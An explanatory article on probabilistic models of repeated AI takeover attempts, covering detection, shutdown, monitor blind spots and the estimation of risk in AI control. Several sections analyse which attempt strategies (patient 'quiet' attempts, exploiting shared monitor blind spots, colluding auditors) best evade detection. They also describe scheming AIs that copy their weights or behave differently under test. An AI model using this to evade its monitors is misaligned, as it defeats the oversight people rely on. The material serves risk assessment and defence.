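# Probabilistic models of repeated AI takeover attempts with detection and shutdown

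## What the models describe and why repetition matters

An AI takeover is an event in which an advanced AI system gains power that people cannot take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the risk as one of AI that is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Probabilistic models of repeated attempts treat takeover as a series of attempts, though people often discuss its likelihood as if there were only one. Each attempt can succeed, be caught, or fail unnoticed, and after an unnoticed failure the AI can try again. The models combine the odds for a single attempt with what people do after they catch one to calculate the chance that the AI eventually takes over.

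The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment roughly as an AI system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. The report describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may set a goal that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

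Neither of those systems sought power. The argument that misalignment could lead to takeover rests on power being useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues at length that a system that makes plans and understands its own situation will therefore, by default, have reason to gain and keep power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that an AI could be dangerous without being hostile or conscious. It could harm people as a by-product, for example by using up resources they need.

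In these models, an attempt is a single effort by an AI to gain power that people could not take back. Much bad behaviour does not meet this definition. An early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them was misaligned, but it was not trying to take over. An AI that tried to copy its own weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) off its developer's servers would more plausibly count as an attempt.

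What counts as an attempt is partly a choice. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term "catastrophe attempt" for any attempt at an outcome that developers have declared unacceptable, and notes that a competent attempt could be defined to include just sending a request to a protein-sequencing lab. Under a definition that broad, more attempts are caught at a harmless early stage and a smaller share succeed, even though the AI is the same. Two people's estimates of the odds per attempt may therefore differ only because they define an attempt differently.

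### Three ways an attempt can end

Suppose a bookkeeper tries to steal from the firm. If the bookkeeper wires the money abroad and disappears before the audit, the attempt succeeds. If a colleague spots the forged invoice before the money moves, the attempt is detected. If the bank rejects the transfer because of a mistyped account number and nobody asks why, the attempt is a silent failure. The firm loses no money, but it doesn't learn of the attempt, so the bookkeeper keeps the job and can try again.

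The models give each outcome of a single attempt a probability. The success probability, s, is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The detection probability, d, is the chance that people catch it before it succeeds. The probability of silent failure, in which the attempt fails and nobody notices, is 1 − s − d. With invented values of 1 percent for s and 9 percent for d, 90 percent of attempts would fail silently. An attempt that people notice only once they can no longer undo it counts as a success.

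Carlsmith gave an early account of what happens after a catch, which he called "correction". Correction means that people notice an AI system seeking power in ways nobody intended and prevent it from getting or keeping that power. Some cases look easy, such as when a lab sees that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Correction looks very hard if an AI has hacked into an unknown number of computers and copied itself onto them, because people may know precisely what happened and still be unable to get rid of it.

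The simplest models assume that every catch is of the easy kind. In these models, shutdown means that people withdraw the AI after detection and it can make no further attempts. That assumption fits the Bitcoin case well enough, but not the case of the scattered copies.

Carlsmith also argues that a catch can matter beyond the system caught. He expects the first signs of trouble to come from weaker systems, which are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will notice. He calls these early catches "warning shots". They are evidence about the methods that produced the system, and so about other systems built the same way. After a bad enough incident, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign agreements, and whole classes of system might become unacceptable. He points to nuclear power, which the US and other countries cut back after high-profile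 accidents.

Carlsmith thinks that might well be enough but isn't guaranteed to be, partly because a correction may fix the behaviour people saw without fixing its cause. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people can detect. Another reason is that more capable systems are better at predicting which attempts people will catch, so they may make fewer detectable attempts whether or not anyone has fixed their objectives. Developers who see fewer warning shots could then conclude that the problem has gone away. In the models, a falling number of catches could mean either that the AI has stopped trying or that d has dropped. Even if everyone gets the warning, some developers may carry on anyway, for profit or for fear of a competitor.

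### Why the odds of one attempt are not enough

Take the simplest way of adding up repeated attempts. Each succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent (the outcome of one tells nothing about the outcome of another), and a failure has no consequences at all. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For any p above zero, the probability of at least one success tends to 1 as n grows. With an invented p of 1 percent, that probability is about 9.6 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after a hundred, and more than 99 percent after five hundred. If p is 0.1 percent, it takes a thousand attempts to reach 63 percent. In this model, making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed means that it takes about ten times as many attempts to reach the same total risk, but it provides no lasting safety.

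Large values of n are plausible. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues already described OpenAI's deployment of GPT-4 as a collection of millions of running copies. They write about "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a set of AI systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe over a given period, with an acceptable probability of perhaps 0.1 percent. They divide a deployment into small subsystems, such as one AI agent and the software that monitors it, and ask how likely it is that at least one of them causes a disaster by itself. They write that a naive model would give each of n subsystems the same independent probability p of doing so, which leads to the formula above.

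They reject the naive formula mainly because it assumes that the thousandth attempt takes place under the same conditions as the first, when developers may observe failed attempts and react to them. If developers see an AI making a competent effort to copy its weights off their servers, they will probably scrutinize every similar system more closely, making the next attempt less likely to succeed.

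Clymer and colleagues use the term "response policy" for whatever developers do after a failed attempt. They illustrate it with a fairly extreme policy, "one and done", under which developers respond to a single clear and competent attempt by withdrawing all their AI systems until somebody has reapproved the safety case. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before developers catch any. The chance of this is the eventual win probability, W, which most of the models are meant to calculate.

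Two extreme cases show how far W can move while the odds of a single attempt stay put. Keep s at the invented 1 percent. If people never catch anything, d is zero, every failure is silent, and the naive formula is right: an AI that can go on trying indefinitely will almost surely win. Now suppose people catch every attempt that doesn't succeed, so that d is 99 percent. The first attempt settles the matter, and W is 1 percent, no matter how many more the AI would have made. Somebody who knew only s could not tell these two situations apart. (For the cases in between, W is s/(s + d) if the attempts are independent, though Clymer and colleagues add straight away that real ones would not be.)

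"One and done" is an acknowledged simplification. Real developers might withdraw only some of their systems, or keep them all running and devote more computing power to monitoring. Such policies fall somewhere between the two models, because getting caught sets the AI back but doesn't end the series of attempts.

Clymer and colleagues split the overall risk of takeover into two factors, the chance that any competent attempt occurs during the period and the chance, given that one does, that an attempt succeeds before people catch one. W is only the second factor. If the chance of any attempt were 10 percent and W were 5 percent (again, invented figures), the overall risk would be 0.5 percent, still five times the 0.1 percent threshold. Someone who thinks AI systems will never attempt a takeover can therefore accept the models' results for W and still not worry. Opinion is sharply divided on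 the first factor. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

### Whether people would notice in time

Much therefore depends on d, but experts disagree on whether people are likely to detect misaligned AI before it is in control (Rendall et al., October 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the same split. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others find them implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to identify and stop dangerous behaviour. Those who expect monitoring to succeed are in effect claiming that d is high and that correction works.

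Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, would have an incentive to deceive its designers if it had goals of its own. They doubt that anyone could simply shut it down, since it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Because their argument is about superintelligent systems, it doesn't show that d is low for the weaker systems that would come first, which is where Carlsmith expects most of the warning shots.

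Better AI pushes d both up and down. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, an essay from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes the situation as a race. More advanced AI will be better at evading monitors and also better at building them, but whether it helps build them depends on whether people have been able to catch and fix any uncooperative tendencies along the way. People who keep up therefore get AI's help in keeping up, while those who fall behind lose the tools they relied on, which the essay describes as a stable loss of control. If this is right, it is slightly odd to ask for a single value of d, because early luck could determine whether it ends up high or low.

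Nobody can work out d from a list of incidents either. Developers have caught AI systems in a range of lesser misbehaviour, but a list of those cases leaves out attempts that failed without being noticed. If five attempts are known, there could have been only five, all of them caught, or there could have been 505, of which about 1 percent were caught.

Controlled tests avoid that problem, since the testers know how many attempts took place. Clymer and colleagues suggest building mock environments, having the AI pursue the best strategies available to it, and recording how often it succeeds and how often the monitors catch it. This is probably the most direct way to estimate s and d, but the estimates carry over to the real task only if the testers have thought of the strategies that a real AI would use. Clymer and colleagues concede that testers are unlikely to think of them all. The *International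 AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that AI models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, both estimates can be wrong.

No one has measured s for a real takeover. No takeover has happened, and the absence of successes is weak evidence about s unless one also knows how many serious attempts there have been.

The closest thing to an estimate of s in this literature is Carlsmith's 40 percent chance that AI power-seeking would go on to disempower more or less all of humanity, given that it had already done over a trillion dollars of damage. But that figure covers many systems at once and already allows for people's efforts to stop them, so it is closer to W than to s, and there is no way to derive the odds of one attempt from it. Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable. His overall estimate of existential catastrophe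 from power-seeking AI by 2070 rose from about 5 percent in April 2021 to above 10 percent by May 2022, and when he tried low and high values for his premises, the original estimate ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Any s used in a model of repeated attempts is at least this uncertain, so it is more useful to know how W changes with s and d than to know its value for any one pair of them.

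## The basic model: independent attempts with three outcomes

The formula W = s/(s + d) comes from a model that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described in a 2024 comment on *Buck's Shortform* (Buck, 2019), his running page of short posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Redwood Research works on AI control, meaning ways to stop an AI from causing a catastrophe even if it is trying to. Shlegeris offers the model as a simplification for "concentrated failures", where a small number of bad actions by an AI could cause an unacceptable outcome.

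The basic model describes a deployment on two scales. On the small scale, the AI uses a single task to make a takeover attempt, which ends in success, detection or silent failure. On the large scale, the deployment is a long run of such tasks. The AI wins if an attempt succeeds. People win if they catch the AI or if the tasks run out first.

A reader asked why the model doesn't separate successes that people notice from those they don't. Buck replied that people would find out eventually, and that ignoring the difference wasn't totally correct but seemed fine given all the other approximations.

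Buck also often ignores the case where the tasks run out. He thinks frequent attempts are the AI's right strategy in many games of this kind, and if the AI makes attempts often enough, one of them will almost surely succeed or expose it before the work is finished. The outcome then depends on whether the first success or the first detection comes sooner.

### From one attempt to the whole series

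Suppose the AI is about to make an attempt, and call its chance of eventually winning W. With probability s the attempt succeeds and the AI has won. With probability d people catch it and it has lost. With probability 1 − s − d the attempt fails silently. The AI is then back where it started, facing the same odds as before, so its chance of eventually winning is W again. Adding up the ways to win gives

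W = s + (1 − s − d)W.

Moving the W terms to one side leaves (s + d)W = s, and so

W = s/(s + d).

The last step holds only if s + d is above zero. If attempts can neither succeed nor lead to detection, the series goes on forever and the AI never wins.

Adding up the AI's chances of winning on each attempt gives the same answer. It wins on the first attempt with probability s, on the second after one silent failure with probability (1 − s − d)s, on the third after two silent failures with probability (1 − s − d)^2 × s, and so on. These terms form a geometric series that sums to s/(s + d).

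Probability theorists call the general result the craps principle, after the dice game. A craps player whose first roll is a 4 keeps rolling two dice until they total 4, which wins, or 7, which loses. Of the 36 equally likely rolls, three total 4 and six total 7, so the player wins with probability 3/(3 + 6), or one third. The other 27 rolls lengthen the game without making either result more likely. Silent failures have the same effect in the takeover model, so W is the share of decisive attempts (those that end the series) that succeed.

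Clymer and colleagues give the same formula for the chance that an attempt succeeds before people catch one. Buck describes the AI's probability of victory as the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of getting caught, s/d, but that ratio is actually the odds of an AI victory. The odds and the probability are close when catches far outnumber successes. For example, if s is 1 percent and d is 9 percent, the ratio is about 11 percent and the probability is 10 percent. But if success and detection are equally likely, the ratio is 1, which would mean certain victory if it were a probability, while the AI's actual chance is 50 percent.

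The formula also makes it less important to decide exactly what counts as an attempt. Suppose one analyst counts only serious efforts, and another also counts nine idle probes for every serious effort, none of which can succeed or attract attention. The second analyst's s and d are each one tenth of the first's, so their ratio is the same and both analysts get the same W. They will disagree only if one of them leaves out events that could end the series, such as an early, harmless-looking step that would lead to shutdown if people noticed it.

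### A worked example

The figures in the worked examples here are illustrative. They come from putting invented values into the formulas, and no study stands behind them.

With the same values as before, s = 1 percent and d = 9 percent, W is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. This value of s is at least not absurd. In a separate comment, Buck writes that it wouldn't shock him if an early scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers, had only about a 1 percent chance per try of escaping even a fairly irresponsible lab. That is a guess, and it concerns escape, which may fall well short of takeover.

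The series lasts ten attempts on average. To see why, call the expected number N. There is always at least one attempt, and with probability 1 − s − d the AI has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − s − d)N. This gives

N = 1/(s + d),

which is 1/0.10 in the example. The typical story is therefore about nine silent failures and then a decisive attempt, though individual cases vary a lot. More than half of all series end within seven attempts, while about one in eight is still going after twenty.

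The length of a series doesn't affect who wins it. The decisive attempt has a 10 percent chance of success whether it is the first or the fiftieth. After fifty silent failures, the AI's chance of eventually winning is still 10 percent, provided that the assumed values of s and d are correct.

Without detection, an AI with the same s would almost surely succeed eventually. A d of 9 percent limits its chance of ever succeeding to 10 percent. Monitoring that misses about nine attempts in ten can therefore greatly reduce the risk, provided that a single detection permanently stops the AI.

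A W of 10 percent would not meet the most cautious of several standards that Buck says a developer might adopt, which is a less than 1 percent chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent if the model is trying pretty hard. The second figure is in effect a ceiling on W, counting escape as success. Keeping W below 5 percent requires d to be more than 19 times s, so with an s of 1 percent, people would have to catch more than 19 percent of attempts, about twice as many as in the example. The two limits are consistent if the model has about a 20 percent chance of trying hard, because 20 percent of 5 percent is 1 percent.

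### When the attempts run out

Real deployments end. Suppose the AI has time for at most n attempts. The chance that all n fail silently is (1 − s − d)^n, so the chance that one of them is decisive is 1 minus that. A decisive attempt is a success with probability s/(s + d), whenever it comes. The AI's chance of winning within n attempts is therefore

W × [1 − (1 − s − d)^n].

With n = 1 this reduces to s, as it should, and with d = 0 it becomes the naive formula for attempts without any detection. For s = 1 percent and d = 9 percent, it gives the following illustrative results:

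| Attempts available | AI wins | People catch the AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 36.9% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 58.6% | 34.9% |
| 20 | 8.8% | 79.1% | 12.2% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 89.5% | 0.5% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

An AI that gets only five attempts wins 4.1 percent of the time, and one that gets exactly ten wins 6.5 percent of the time. The chance with ten attempts is lower than with unlimited attempts, even though an unlimited series lasts ten attempts on average, because about a third of unlimited series run longer than that.

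Silent failures matter only when there is a deadline, because each one then uses up an attempt that the AI can't replace. Otherwise the AI can always try again on the same terms. A second AI with an s of 0.1 percent and a d of 0.9 percent has the same ratio of s to d as the AI in the example, so its W is also 10 percent if there is no limit, although its series takes a hundred attempts on average. But with five attempts the second AI wins only about 0.5 percent of the time, against 4.1 percent for the first. With a hundred attempts it wins 6.3 percent of the time, while the first AI is already practically at 10 percent.

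A measure that makes most attempts end with the AI neither succeeding nor being caught, without changing the ratio of successes to catches, therefore only delays the outcome. The delay can be very useful if the deployment is short, or if people will use the time to improve their defences. It does not help against an AI that will run indefinitely under the same conditions.

When there are few attempts and each is unlikely to end the series, the AI's chance of success is close to n × s. The detection probability d has little effect because most series in a short deployment end before detection is likely to stop them. For five attempts at 1 percent each, n × s gives 5 percent, not far above the exact 4.1 percent.

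For the same reason, approving an AI for one short period after another can be misleading. Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case should cover a fixed "deployment window" and that regulators should reassess the system before anyone extends the window. If each window has room for five attempts, the AI in the example has a 4.1 percent chance of winning in the first. If regulators renew the approval up to three times, each time only if nothing has come to light, the AI gets up to twenty attempts, and its chance of winning over the whole period, calculated before the first attempt, is 8.8 percent. A quiet first window gives no reassurance in this model, because the AI may have made attempts that failed undetected. A reassessment lowers the risk only if it changes s or d, or if it leads people to withdraw the AI.

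### How much better detection can help

Developers can lower W by making attempts less likely to succeed or by catching more of them. Without a deadline, the odds of takeover depend only on s/d, so dividing s by any factor lowers W as much as multiplying d by the same factor. For example, halving s from 1 to 0.5 percent or doubling d from 9 to 18 percent changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:18, which lowers W from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent.

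The equivalence fails under a deadline. If the AI has only five attempts, doubling d reduces its chance of success from 4.1 to about 3.4 percent, but halving s reduces it to about 2.1 percent. Detection prevents later attempts, of which a short series has few, while a lower s reduces the risk from the first attempt on.

Detection also can't reduce W below s, because s and d can't add up to more than 100 percent. The values below are again illustrative and assume unlimited attempts.

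| Success probability (s) | d = 1% | d = 9% | d = 50% | Every failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 5% | 83% | 36% | 9.1% | 5% |

The first improvements in detection reduce W the most. When s is 1 percent, raising d from 1 to 9 percent cuts W by 40 percentage points, while going from 50 percent to perfect detection of failures cuts it by only one point. Catching failed attempts can't bring W below 1 percent when s is 1 percent. For that, at least some of the attempts that would have succeeded have to fail.

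Better detection can raise d in two ways. An investigator can find failed attempts in old logs, which turns silent failures into detections and leaves s unchanged. A monitor can stop dangerous actions before they take effect, which can also turn successes into detections and so lower s. Only the second method can push W below the original s.

The share of an AI's actions that people can examine limits the first kind. Buck calls the proportion of actions that can be audited, meaning investigated further for evidence that the AI is scheming, a crucial bottleneck in preventing high-stakes failures. He writes that humans alone could audit only a tiny fraction of what AI agents do. If developers rely entirely on auditing a random tenth of actions after the fact, d can't exceed about 10 percent however good the auditors are, so if s is 1 percent, W can't fall below about 9 percent. He would like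 AIs to help with the auditing, but notes that untrusted models might collude with the AI they are checking.

### Bold and quiet attempts

Suppose the AI can now choose between two kinds of attempt instead of having only one. A bold attempt might be an open assault on a data centre's defences, which either succeeds or is detected, with an s of 20 percent and a d of 80 percent. A quiet attempt might be a small flaw slipped into a piece of code in the hope that it later opens a way out. If its s and d are both 0.1 percent, the other 99.8 percent of quiet attempts fail unnoticed.

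A single bold attempt is two hundred times as likely to succeed as a single quiet one, but it ends the series at once, so a bold AI wins 20 percent of the time. An AI that makes only quiet attempts, and can make them without limit, wins 50 percent of the time, after five hundred attempts on average.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by s gives W = 1/(1 + d/s), so W depends only on the ratio of s to d. An attacker with unlimited patience should therefore pick the kind of attempt with the highest s/d, even if its s is tiny. This ratio is 1 to 4 for the bold attempt and 1 to 1 for the quiet one.

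Patience helps the AI only if it is consistent. If one attempt in a hundred is bold and the rest are quiet, W drops from 50 percent to about 25 percent, because a bold attempt is much more likely to be decisive than a quiet one. If half the attempts are bold, W is barely above 20 percent and the advantage is almost gone. With many copies of an AI, nearly all of them would have to stick to the quiet strategy for it to work.

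A deadline can reverse the ranking. With only 100 attempts, the quiet AI wins about 9 percent of the time, less than half as often as the bold one. It needs 256 attempts for its chance of winning to pass 20 percent. An AI with 100 attempts would do better to make 99 quiet attempts and then, if it has neither won nor been shut down, a bold one, which gives it about a 25 percent chance overall.

This affects how testers should estimate s and d. Clymer and colleagues recommend assuming that the AI pursues the best strategy available to it, but the best strategy for a single attempt may be a poor one for a long series. If testers reward the AI only for succeeding, they will train it towards the bold attempt and report a 20 percent risk, when the same AI could have a 50 percent chance of eventually succeeding in a long deployment. To assess the risk of a long deployment, testers should have the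 AI look for the strategy with the highest ratio of successes to catches.

Measuring that ratio takes a lot of tests. Say that testers run a thousand mock attempts, of which 10 succeed, 90 are detected and 900 fail silently. The estimate of W is 10 percent, but only the hundred decisive attempts carry any information about it, and sampling error alone leaves a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 17 percent. If there had been 90 detections and no successes at all, a W of 3 percent would still be compatible with the results. To show with the same sort of confidence that W is below 0.1 percent, the risk threshold that Clymer and colleagues mention, testers would need about 3,000 detections without a single success. (They could make do with fewer if they had good grounds for thinking that the AI would probably never make an attempt in the first place.)

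An AI can choose the best ratio only if it roughly knows the odds. Buck lists several conservative assumptions in his own research on control, including that the AIs know exactly which safety measures are in use, that all their copies can follow one coordinated strategy, and that they can make attempts at a precisely chosen rate, such as 0.01 percent of the time. He doesn't think most of the risk comes from situations where all these assumptions hold, partly because some schemers will choose their strategies badly. The quiet strategy is quite sensitive to such mistakes. If the AI believes that people catch 0.1 percent of quiet attempts but the true figure is 1 percent, its W is about 9 percent, and the bold strategy would have been better.

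### What the result assumes

The derivation uses only a few lines of algebra, but each line depends on something about the world:

- Every attempt ends in exactly one of the three ways, and a success is final.
- The odds are the same after a silent failure as they were before it.
- Attempts happen one at a time, so that people can respond to one before the next begins.
- A single detection leads to immediate and complete shutdown.
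- The AI goes on making attempts until one is decisive, and nobody withdraws it for another reason first.

The second assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because s and d can vary as long as their ratio stays the same and the series is still certain to end. Suppose that monitoring and the AI's opportunities both vary, so that s and d are 1 and 9 percent on weekdays and 2 and 18 percent at weekends. Every decisive attempt still has a 10 percent chance of being a success, so W is still 10 percent. The model becomes unreliable when the ratio changes, or when a hidden fact such as a blind spot in the monitoring affects many attempts at once.

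If the last assumption is wrong, the chance of takeover is smaller than W for given values of s and d, because the AI may give up, run out of tasks or go out of service before a decisive outcome. Buck's model ignores deployments that finish naturally, so if anything it overstates the danger, though it could err in the other direction if the other assumptions fail.

The formula assumes that a single detection reduces the AI's chances of success to zero. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* makes a weaker claim, that once developers have caught a model trying to escape, the situation changes substantially in ways that are bad for the model's chances. Buck himself finds it plausible that developers will knowingly deploy AIs that are fairly obviously scheming, out of irresponsibility or because of competitive pressure, and that further training may not make the AIs stop. If developers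 shut the AI down only after several catches, or never, W is higher than s/(s + d).

Clymer and colleagues single out the assumption that silent failures leave the odds unchanged. An AI that fails unnoticed may learn something about the defences and use it on the next attempt, which would raise s, lower d, or both. To account for this, they suggest giving the AI a conservative number of failed practice attempts in the test environment before measuring how often it succeeds. The measured odds then include the effect of that learning, so using them for every attempt, including the first, overstates the early risk. It is harder to say how many practice attempts are enough. In the example with s = 1 percent and d = 9 percent, nine practice failures are about as many as the average series contains, but more than a third of series contain more.

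## Correlated and simultaneous attempts

The formula W = s/(s + d) assumes that the odds are known and that attempts have nothing else in common. Real attempts may have a lot in common. Suppose the auditors of the bookkeeper's firm never look at the petty cash account. Every theft from petty cash then goes unnoticed, and always for the same reason. An AI could benefit in the same way from a blind spot in its monitors or a flaw in the servers' security, neither of which need come or go between one attempt and the next. (An AI that learns from its failures creates a different kind of dependence, in which the odds themselves change as the series goes on.)

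### A hidden fact fixed in advance

A model of such attempts has two stages. Before the first attempt, chance settles the facts about the defences, and with them the values of s and d. The AI then makes its attempts, which are independent given those values. An outsider who doesn't know the facts has to work out W for each possibility and average the results. If possibility i has probability q_i, then

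average W = Σ q_i × s_i/(s_i + d_i),

where Σ means adding up over all the possibilities. The tempting shortcut is to average s and d first and put the averages into the formula for independent attempts. This gives the plug-in estimate, which can be badly wrong.

The approach comes from research on software reliability. An engineer who needs an extremely reliable program, say for flight control, can have several teams write it separately and let the versions vote on each output. If the versions fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens when some inputs are harder than others. For each input, they defined the "intensity" of coincident errors as the proportion of possible programmers whose version would get it wrong. Even versions written separately can fail together,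 because they all have to handle the same hard inputs.

They illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. One of the two conditions is picked at random, with equal probability, and both coins are tossed under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but the chance that both do is 0.5 × 0.4^2 + 0.5 × 0.6^2 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. For someone who doesn't know the condition, tails on one coin is weak evidence that the second condition holds, and therefore that the other coin also landed tails.

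Eckhardt and Lee prove that versions fail independently only if the intensity is the same for practically every input, and that the variance of the intensity measures the departure from independence. A low failure rate therefore doesn't show that versions fail independently. They had no data on real intensities, so they assumed a distribution in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures and a few cause up to 10 percent of versions to fail. A single version would then fail about twice in ten thousand runs. Five versions would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under the assumed distribution it takes seventeen.

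The takeover model replaces the input with the state of the defences and each program version with an attempt.

The same distinction affects the naive formula without detection. If an AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying the world each month, independently of other months, the risk over five years is about 95 percent. *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the 5 percent may instead express doubt about what kind of world we live in. If there is a 5 percent chance that the AI destroys the world on its first day and a 95 percent chance that it is completely safe, the risk stays at 5 percent however long the AI runs.

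Risk from ignorance compounds over repeated attempts when each attempt meets a new unknown fact, but not when they all share the same one. A commenter on the post imagines a well-meaning AI that fails on 1 percent of possible questions, with nobody knowing which. Each new question has a roughly independent chance of being one of them, so the total risk of failure grows with the number of questions.

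### Doubt about detection and doubt about success

The following examples use invented values, purely as illustrations. In the blind-spot example, s is 1 percent for certain. There is a 10 percent chance that the monitors have a complete blind spot for the AI's method, so that d is zero, and a 90 percent chance that d is 30 percent. With a blind spot, the AI can keep trying until it wins, so W is 100 percent. Without one, W is 1/31, or about 3.2 percent. The average is

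0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 3.2% = 12.9%.

The average value of d is 27 percent, which gives a plug-in estimate of only 1/28, or 3.6 percent.

Uncertainty about d always has this effect when s is fixed. The derivative of W with respect to d is −s/(s + d)^2, and the second derivative is 2s/(s + d)^3, which is positive. W is therefore convex in d, so a decrease in d raises the risk more than an equal increase lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of W over the possible values of d is at least as large as W at the average d.

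With s still at 1 percent and d averaging 27 percent, the average W can range from 3.6 percent, if d is certain to be 27 percent, to 73 percent, if d is either zero or 99 percent.

The possible blind spot accounts for ten percentage points of the 12.9 percent risk in the example. Doubling the detection rate outside it, from 30 to 60 percent, lowers the average W only to 11.5 percent, while halving the chance of a blind spot lowers it to 8.1 percent. Developers in this position would do better to look for kinds of attack that their monitors never catch than to improve detection of the kinds they already catch fairly often.

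Doubt about s instead makes the average W lower than the plug-in estimate. In the security-flaw example, d is known to be 10 percent. There is a 10 percent chance that the servers have a flaw the AI can exploit, in which case s is 10 percent; otherwise s is zero. With the flaw, the AI wins half the time, so the average W is 5 percent. The plug-in estimate uses the average s of 1 percent and comes to 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

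Here the second derivative of W with respect to s is −2d/(s + d)^3, which is negative when d is positive. W is concave in s, so Jensen's inequality reverses. Raising s when it is already high adds little to an AI's chance of winning, and a hidden flaw concentrates the AI's chances of success in those cases.

Often both s and d are uncertain. The plug-in estimate of W divides the average s by the average of s + d. Because s equals W × (s + d) in every possible situation, the result is an average of W that weights each situation by its probability multiplied by (s + d), the chance that an attempt is decisive. Only 1 percent of attempts are decisive with a blind spot, compared with 31 percent without one, so the estimate gives the blind spot a weight of about 0.4 percent, although its probability is 10 percent. In the security-flaw example, attempts are more often decisive if the flaw exists,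 so the estimate gives the flaw too much weight, 18 percent. The plug-in estimate is too low if W tends to be high where attempts are seldom decisive.

Testers can make this mistake without writing down a model. If they run the same number of mock attempts in each of many test environments, pool the successes and detections, and calculate a single ratio, they get the plug-in estimate. An environment in which the monitors never catch anything hardly affects this estimate, because few of the attempts there end in either success or detection. To estimate the average risk, they would have to calculate W for each environment and then average the results.

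### A convenient assumption that hides the effect

Statisticians often use a Dirichlet distribution to describe uncertainty about the probabilities of several outcomes. For takeover attempts, it has three positive parameters: a for success, b for detection and c for silent failure. The average value of s, the probability of success, is a/(a + b + c), and that of d, the probability of detection, is b/(a + b + c). The parameters behave like counts of past outcomes, so after 10 successes, 90 detections and 900 silent failures in testing, a statistician updates the distribution by adding those numbers to a, b and c respectively.

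The beta distribution, which is the Dirichlet for two outcomes, is already common in work on repeated attempts by AI. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, use it to describe how a model's chance of solving a problem varies across problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that a scaled form of it fits the success rates of language models on mathematics problems and of attempts to get AI systems to comply with harmful requests. The Dirichlet would be a natural choice for an analyst who wanted to add detection as another outcome.

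With a Dirichlet distribution, however, the average W always equals the plug-in estimate. Drawing s and d from this distribution is equivalent to drawing the chance that an attempt is decisive, s + d, and independently drawing W, the share of decisive attempts that succeed. W follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, so its average is a/(a + b). The plug-in estimate is the average s divided by the average s + d, which is also a/(a + b) because the common denominator a + b + c cancels. Since W is independent of how often attempts are decisive, giving more weight to situations where they are decisive more often does not change its average.

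Suppose, for example, that a = 0.1, b = 2.7 and c = 7.2. The averages are the same as in the blind-spot example, 1 percent for s and 27 percent for d, but d is more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points instead of 9. The average W is nevertheless only 3.6 percent, compared with 12.9 percent in the blind-spot example, because uncertainty about d still raises the average W but uncertainty about s lowers it by exactly the same amount.

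A Dirichlet distribution can't represent the effect of a blind spot on W. A blind spot removes detection without changing the chance of success, so W is highest where attempts are least often decisive, and no Dirichlet allows that pattern. An analyst could therefore try thousands of Dirichlets, find that uncertainty never changes the average W, and wrongly conclude that correlation is harmless. The effect is easy to restore with a mixture of two Dirichlets, one for the case with a blind spot and one for the case without, but the analyst then has to choose the probability of a blind spot to weight them.

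### Whether monitors share blind spots

Using several monitors reduces the chance that a harmful action goes undetected, but by less if they tend to miss the same actions. Suppose one monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions and a second misses 5 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.5 percent of harmful actions get past both. But if the first monitor also misses everything the second misses, 5 percent get past both, and the first monitor adds nothing.

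Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the monitors' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both go wrong together is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairs of AI models judged the same claims, with their judgments taken either from their written answers or from readings of their internal activity. For the internal readings, the average correlation between errors was 0.28. In the two-monitor example, this correlation would raise the joint miss rate from 0.5 percent to about 2.3 percent.

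Choosing models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method that share rose slightly.

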